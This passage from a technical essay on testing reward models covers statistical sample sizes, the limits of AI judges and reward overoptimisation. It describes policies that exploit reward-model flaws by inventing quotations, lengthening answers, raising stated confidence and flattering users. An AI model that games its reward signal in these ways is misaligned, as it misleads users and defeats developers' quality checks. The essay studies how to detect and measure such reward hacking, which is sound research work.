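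Even then, passing shows only that a reward model's choices are about as good as those of one more typical annotator. That is a low bar, because a reward model's quirks affect every answer it scores, while one annotator's quirks are diluted by other people's labels in a human dataset. A stricter check is to compare the model with a second reward model trained from the same base model on human labels.

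Both reward models should score the same test pairs. If they match people on 71% and 68% of pairs and pick different answers on 20%, about 850 pairs would be enough to estimate the 3-point difference to within 3 points. With separate test sets, each model would need about 1,800 pairs.

These tests use only the order of the scores. A developer who plans to use reinforcement learning should also measure the Bradley–Terry loss on the held-out labels, because this loss penalises exaggerated gaps between scores.

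### How many labels does a test need?

If a reward model matches people on a share p of n independent labels, the 95% margin of error is

$$\pm\,1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For an agreement rate of 70%, the margin of error is ±9 points with 100 labels, ±3 with 900 and ±1 with about 8,100. Banerjee and colleagues used a price of $1.30 per label for human comparisons. At that price, 900 labels would cost $1,170, which is small compared with the cost of developing a model.

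The formula assumes one label per pair. Three labels on each of 300 pairs also make 900, but labels on the same pair tend to agree, which widens the margin. If two people agree on 70% of pairs, the margin is ±3.8 points instead of ±3. This modest loss of precision is worth accepting because repeated labels also measure how often people agree, and without that, a reward model's 70% match with human labels is hard to interpret.

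An overall agreement rate, however precise, cannot reveal a serious failure on a rare kind of question. Suppose that 2% of prompts involve a conflict between an ill person's wishes and those of the family. On these prompts, 70% of people prefer the answer that respects the ill person's wishes, but the reward model always scores the other answer higher, so it matches people 30% of the time. If it matches them 70% of the time on all other prompts, its overall rate is 69.2%, just 0.8 points lower than if it had matched them 70% of the time everywhere. Even if people were unanimous on these prompts, always favoring the answer they rejected would lower the overall rate by at most 2 points.

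A random sample of 900 prompts would include about 18 of this kind, too few for a precise estimate. A separate sample of 100 would show a match rate of about 30%, give or take 9 points, which is clearly different from 70%. To find 100 such prompts at random, the developer would have to look through about 5,000. A language model can do most of the searching, because it only has to recognise the topic, not decide which answer is better. It can miss some conflicts, so people who face them should write some of the prompts too. When calculating an overall match rate, the developer has to give the extra prompts a combined weight of 2%, their true share of all prompts.

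Checking many conflicts again raises the problem of multiple tests. With 20 topics and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Collecting a second sample for any topic that looks bad is an inexpensive way to tell real failures from false alarms.

### How many human labels can a judge save?

It is tempting to have a judge label most of the test set and use people only to correct its errors. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how much this can help. For each test item, let s be 1 if the evaluated model succeeds according to people and 0 if it fails, and let s̃ be the judge's verdict on the same item. If ρ is the correlation between s and s̃, then unlimited judge verdicts can make each human label worth at most

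$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels. No unbiased method that treats the judge as a black box can do better. They also prove that ρ² is at most one half when the judge agrees with people no more often than the evaluated model succeeds. In that situation a judge can at best halve the number of human labels.

The experiments used a general-knowledge test and expert votes from MT-Bench. The saving stayed below a factor of two, often well below, except when strong models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model.

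The limit is even tighter when the judge also supplied the training labels. Suppose that a reward model and a judge each match people on 70% of pairs. For each pair, s is 1 if the reward model picks the person's choice, and s̃ is 1 if it picks the judge's. If their mistakes are independent, ρ² is about 0.14, and adding the judge's labels makes 1,000 human labels as informative as about 1,160. If the reward model has learned from the judge and they agree on 85% of pairs, ρ² falls to about 0.03 and the equivalent number to about 1,035, because the judge mostly confirms the reward model's choices whether or not people would.

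High agreement between a judge and people doesn't guarantee that using the judge will reduce the number of human judgments needed. If people accept 90% of a policy's answers and a judge accepts a random 90%, they agree on 82% of answers and the judge's acceptance rate is exactly right, but its verdicts contain no information about which answers people accept. High agreement also allows a large bias. A judge that agrees with people 85% of the time can overstate or understate a model's success rate by up to 15 points, so it could rank two models wrongly even if their true success rates differed by almost 30 points.

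The limit does not apply where judging is much easier than doing the task, or where a developer can train a specialised evaluator. Neither exception helps much when people disagree, because their disagreement limits how accurately any judge can predict an individual's choice.

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) uses the same idea to plan how many human labels a study needs. If a study would need n* human labels without a judge, it still needs at least n*(1 − ρ²) with one, where ρ now measures how well the judge's ratings predict the human ones. If n* is 200 and ρ² is 0.7, the minimum is 60, and 65 human labels are enough alongside 2,000 judge ratings. A judge saves fewer labels when the ratings are preferences. Gemini's 68% agreement with Arena users corresponds to a ρ² of about 0.13, so a study that needed 200 human labels would still need at least 174.

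Kim also shows how to divide the human labels when a judge is better at some kinds of item than others. For two equally common kinds, with ρ² at 0.8 and 0.3, the plan that needs the fewest labels uses 33 on the kind the judge predicts well and 61 on the other. The total of 94 is only slightly below the 101 or so that an even split would need. This plan minimises the error in the overall average, but it doesn't ensure enough labels for a rare value conflict, so the developer has to set those aside separately.

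Other recent work models a judge's mistakes explicitly. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, consider a developer who wants to certify that a model's failure rate is below some limit a. A small human-labelled set shows how often the judge flags real failures (TPR) and how often it flags acceptable answers (FPR). If the true failure rate were exactly a, the judge would flag this share of answers:

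$$a' = \mathrm{FPR} + (\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR})\,a$$

The model passes if the judge flags clearly fewer than that, after an allowance for uncertainty in all the estimates.

The table applies their formula to a limit of 25%, with 10,000 judge verdicts and a 5% risk of wrongly certifying a model. The judge's error rates come from 100 answers that people labelled, 25 as failures and 75 as acceptable. A higher figure is better because the test can certify models closer to the limit.

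| Evidence | Highest estimated failure rate that passes |
|---|---|
| 100 human labels alone | 17.9% |
| With a judge that flags 80% of failures and 10% of acceptable answers | 17.2% |
| With a judge that flags 90% of failures and 5% of acceptable answers | 20.3% |
| The better judge, with its error rates known exactly | 24.1% |

The weaker judge makes the test slightly worse than using the human labels alone. The better judge helps, but most of its potential benefit is lost because 100 human labels are too few to estimate its error rates precisely. Feng and colleagues call this loss the oracle gap. Their method certifies fewer good models than prediction-powered inference, which subtracts the judge's average error, but developers can use it to learn what kind of mistake the judge makes.

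A single pair of error rates can also be misleading if the judge is accurate on recipes but poor on medical advice. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) allows the rates to differ between kinds of output, so each kind needs its own human labels.

### Checks for each meaning of "encodes human values"

The amount of testing needed depends on what the developer wants to claim. Each claim in the table needs the checks in its own row and in all the rows above it.

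| Claim | Human judgments to collect | Result that supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The reward model predicts people's choices | Three labels on each of at least 300 new pairs, from people who labelled no training data | It passes the AltRA-Test, people's own agreement is at least 0.2, and it comes close to a reward model trained on human labels |
| People prefer the answers it selects or trains a policy to give | About 800 blind comparisons with the answers people would otherwise get | People prefer the new answers significantly more than half the time |
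| Its rankings match values that people hold on reflection, across groups | About 100 labels per group on each important value conflict, some of them repeated after reflection | It matches each group's considered choices about as well as members of that group match one another |

The 300 pairs are enough to identify a poor reward model but not to measure a 3-point gap between two good ones. Measuring that gap takes the larger samples calculated above. The 800 comparisons give an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 55%, and they have to use answers from the finished system, optimised as strongly as the developer intends.

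Testing the last claim requires a different kind of question, because a quick click may not reflect a settled view. A developer could ask the same people to judge some pairs again two weeks later, or after reading a short argument for each answer. Where their choices change, the reward model should match the later ones at least as well as the earlier ones. Participants should also be able to reject both answers and write what they would have wanted, so that the developer can see how the reward model scores it against the other two.

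Five groups and three conflicts would take 1,500 labels, not counting repeats. When even members of the same group are split nearly in half, one score per answer cannot match all their preferences, so the developer has to decide whose preference the reward model should follow.

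## Do the checks still hold when a model is optimised against the reward?

A reward model that agrees with people on ordinary pairs of answers can still choose a bad answer from a large set, because optimisation favours overrated answers as well as the best ones.

Suppose 2% of a policy's answers contain an invented quotation, and the reward model wrongly scores those answers above all others. Exactly one answer has the flaw in 3.9% of random pairs, so the mistake lowers pairwise accuracy by at most 3.9 percentage points. But best-of-N returns a flawed answer whenever any of the N answers has the flaw, which happens with probability 1 − 0.98^N.

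The last column of the table adds invented human judgments. In these, people choose a flawed answer over a random one 20% of the time, and choose the other selected answers 60%, 65% and 70% of the time as N rises.

| N | Selected answers with the flaw | People prefer the selected answer to a random one |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8% | 57% |
| 16 | 28% | 53% |
| 64 | 73% | 34% |

The reward model's score rises with each row of the table. Reinforcement learning has the same effect. If the flaw adds 3 points to any answer's score, ideal training raises the share of answers with the flaw from 2% to 29% when β is 1, and to 89% when β is 0.5. Researchers call it overoptimisation when the score keeps rising while the quality it should measure falls.

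### What the scaling experiments found

Measuring overoptimisation with people is expensive, because each level of optimisation needs many judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced people with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on 90% of the pairs. They then optimised a policy against each smaller model and tracked how the gold model scored the policy's answers.

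Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised policy and the original. For best-of-N the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 1.8 for N = 16 and 3.2 for N = 64. The change in the gold score followed these curves, where a and b are fitted constants that differ between the two methods:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

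The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The researchers chose its form using data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance. Penalising the policy for moving away from the original had much the same effect as stopping training early, and did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the original policy. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. They show that if the reward model's errors were independent of quality and normally distributed, the gold score would rise more slowly but never fall. The fall therefore suggests errors of another kind, such as systematic ones.

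*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, with GPT-4's judgments replacing the gold score. Correcting for length did not solve overoptimization and may have made it worse.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) examines how the peak depends on the number of comparisons, M. With a gold model of 70 billion parameters, the best achievable gain grew roughly in line with √(log M), which rises by only 40% when M goes from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest reward model, log M fitted almost as well. The trend persisted when random noise reversed 33.6% of the labels. Their theory implies that a developer should let the divergence grow only in proportion to log M. They leave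 tests with human preferences to future work.

All three studies used a model in place of human judges. This matters for generated preferences because the reward model can differ from its generator, and the generator can differ from people. When the gold model both labels the training data and scores the optimised policy, the experiment measures only the difference between the reward model and its generator. A reward model that copied its generator perfectly would show no overoptimisation by this measure, even if the policy took on all the generator's biases.

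### When removing one bias creates another

Developers who discover that a reward model overrates a feature often try to remove that feature's effect from the reward. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, show that this can shift the problem to a different feature. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a Skywork reward model and subtracted points for every 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) in an answer. With the largest penalty, average length fell from 204 tokens to 170, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. But accuracy on open-ended trivia fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Training without the penalty changed neither trivia accuracy nor confidence, so the penalty caused both changes.

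The researchers then prove that no score on a fixed set of test answers can reliably distinguish a repaired bias from a substituted or overcorrected one. This applies to accuracy, win rates, correlation with length and any combination of them. It holds even if the tester knows the true value of every answer, so perfect human labels would not help.

The proof describes each answer with three numbers, which we can think of as length, confidence and quality. Only quality has true value, but the reward model adds up all three. The repair subtracts length from this sum. Because the three numbers are uncorrelated on the audit set, the new score no longer depends on length there and depends on the other two as before, so the repair looks flawless.

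Suppose developers use this reward model with four starting policies that differ only in how length correlates with confidence and quality in their answers. Under ideal training, removing length from the reward changes average confidence and average quality each by −1/β times that trait's correlation with length. The table sets β to 1.

| Length–confidence correlation | Length–quality correlation | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
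|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Repair |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Improvement with a side effect |
| −0.5 | 0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Every row of the table has the same audit set and the same two versions of the reward, so any score computed from them is also the same in every row. The paper's example uses a length–confidence correlation of +0.5, which makes confidence fall. Its definition of substitution includes a change in an untargeted feature in either direction, which is broader than the name suggests. But the proof also works with the sign of the correlation reversed, as in the table.

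The theorem assumes single replies, training that reaches the ideal policy, and features that can vary separately. It also assumes that the audit answers follow a different distribution from the starting policy's. If the audit answers were sampled from that policy, a tester who knew β could weight each one by exp(r/β) to estimate the effect of training. That estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers the starting policy rarely writes. In the opening example, only about two of 100 audit answers would contain an invented quotation.

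The result shows that audit scores can be misleading in some cases. A good score can still be useful evidence in practice, but it isn't enough on its own to prove that a repair worked.

The remedy is to optimise policies against the reward before and after the repair, then compare the quality of their answers and the features the repair did not target. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this comparison is enough to identify the repair's outcome, though this is nearly true by definition because they define outcomes by changes in quality and in those features. They recommend using best-of-N or a short training run, with at least two starting policies from different model families, and tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. A bias that moves to an untracked feature will still go unnoticed. The comparison also requires measuring the quality of the new answers, which people must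 do for questions of taste.

A survey of 30 published mitigation studies found none that reported all the necessary evidence. The same paper also retested one published correction for length with five reward models. The correction reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 on one benchmark, but with one of the reward models, best-of-N accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by 3.6 points.

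### Do benchmark scores predict the results?

Reward-model benchmarks also use fixed answers, and they seem to predict best-of-N results better than training results. *RewardBench 2* tested 113 reward models by having each choose the best of 16 answers on seven sets of tasks. Benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers. When policies were trained with PPO against 17 reward models, the benchmark identified the weakest reward models, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. One likely reason is that best-of-16 stays close to the original policy, while training can move much further from it. The tasks were mostly mathematics, coding, factual questions and following instructions, so even the 0.87 correlation is little evidence about which answers people prefer.

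Other studies of training found weaker links. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025), scores on the multilingual M-RewardBench explained less than 10% of the variation among policies trained with 17 reward models, while the paper's own cultural benchmark explained more than 60%. *R-Align* (2026) reports correlations of only 0.22 to 0.38 between judges' accuracy and training results, but 0.95 on one dataset for a score that also checks the judges' reasons. The researchers who proposed the two better predictors also tested them, so independent tests would be useful.

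For *Personalized RewardBench*, the rank correlation was 0.26 with best-of-N results and 0.37 with PPO results, compared with 0.14 or less for two alternatives. All of these values are possible if only six reward models were ranked, in which case a correlation of 0.37 could easily be chance.

Larger reward models may be harder to exploit. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised the reward partly by making answers longer, while answer length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one. Reward models that scored higher on the original RewardBench did not reliably produce better policies.

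In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained judges to compare short stories. Some judges reasoned before giving a verdict, and others gave only a verdict. A larger gold model, trained on Reddit votes, supplied the labels. The reasoning judges matched the gold model's labels more often at every size. But in seven of eight settings, the policy trained against the verdict-only judge reached the higher gold rating. The average lead was 126 Elo points, which means the gold model would rate that policy's story higher about 67% of the time. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. In another experiment, a reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later version of the same judge with 82.3% accuracy.

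These results still depend on the gold model, which also gives verdicts without reasoning. When a different model compared stories from two of the settings, it preferred those from the verdict-only side in 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to half to confirm the advantage. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the policy's highest-rated version began with the same line, a repetition that someone comparing two stories from different policies could not notice.

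### Does generated data make overoptimisation worse?

A single judge labels consistently, so a reward model can copy it closely and may have fewer accidental errors for a policy to exploit. But wherever the judge differs from people, optimisation is likely to magnify the difference.

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared three sets of labels on answers to 10,000 instructions. One set came from crowdworkers, one from a single GPT-4 prompt, and one from 13 simulated annotators, with 25% of their labels flipped at random to imitate human inconsistency. As optimisation increased, win rates rose and then fell with the human and simulated labels, but did not fall with GPT-4's labels.

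This evidence is circular because each kind of annotator judged the policies trained on its own labels, so it doesn't show that GPT-4's labels prevent overoptimisation. People later compared one PPO policy trained on each kind of label with an older OpenAI model. The policy trained on human labels won 55% of the time, the one trained on GPT-4's labels 50%, and the one trained on simulated labels 43%, compared with 44% before PPO. Each figure has a margin of error of about 3.4 points, so the 5-point lead of human labels over GPT-4's is only borderline evidence of a better policy. Testing one policy per kind of label also can't show which kind leads quality to peak earlier or fall further, so the experiment doesn't establish whether generated data makes overoptimisation worse or better than human data does.

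A fair test would optimise the same policy at several strengths against two reward models that differ only in the source of their labels, and have people judge all the results.

### Checking optimised answers with people

A developer with only one reward model can use much the same procedure. The developer takes several hundred new prompts and produces answers at four levels of optimisation, either by best-of-n sampling (with n set to 4, 16, 64 and 256, for example) or from four saved versions of a policy in training. For each prompt, people compare an optimised answer with an unoptimised one from the same starting policy, in random order and without knowing which is which. The developer then repeats the test with a starting policy from another model family.

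If the reward model's score keeps rising while people's preference for the optimised answers falls, the developer should return to weaker optimisation and test again on fresh prompts. Dubois and colleagues paid $242 for people to evaluate one model on 805 instructions. Evaluating two policies at four optimisation strengths would cost about $1,900 at that price, or about $8,400 at the $1.30 per comparison that Banerjee and colleagues use.

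The developer should also measure features of the answers before and after optimisation, including length, stated confidence, flattery and repeated phrases. Optimisation makes overrated features easier to find. In the opening example, an invented quotation appears in about 2 of 100 ordinary answers but 73 of 100 answers chosen by best-of-64. Once a feature has clearly increased, people can judge pairs of answers that differ mainly in that feature to show whether it deserves a higher reward.

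Quick comparisons won't catch everything. In Dubois and colleagues' experiment, average length grew from 278 characters to 570 under best-of-16, and the crowdworkers tended to prefer longer answers. A developer can check whether the optimised answers still win against answers of similar length, and have qualified people verify factual claims. Reviewers should also read a batch of answers from the same policy, since pairwise comparisons would not reveal if nearly all its stories started the same way. The developer has to repeat the check whenever the policy changes, even if the reward model stays the same, because the four policies in Lamparth and colleagues' proof responded differently to the same reward.
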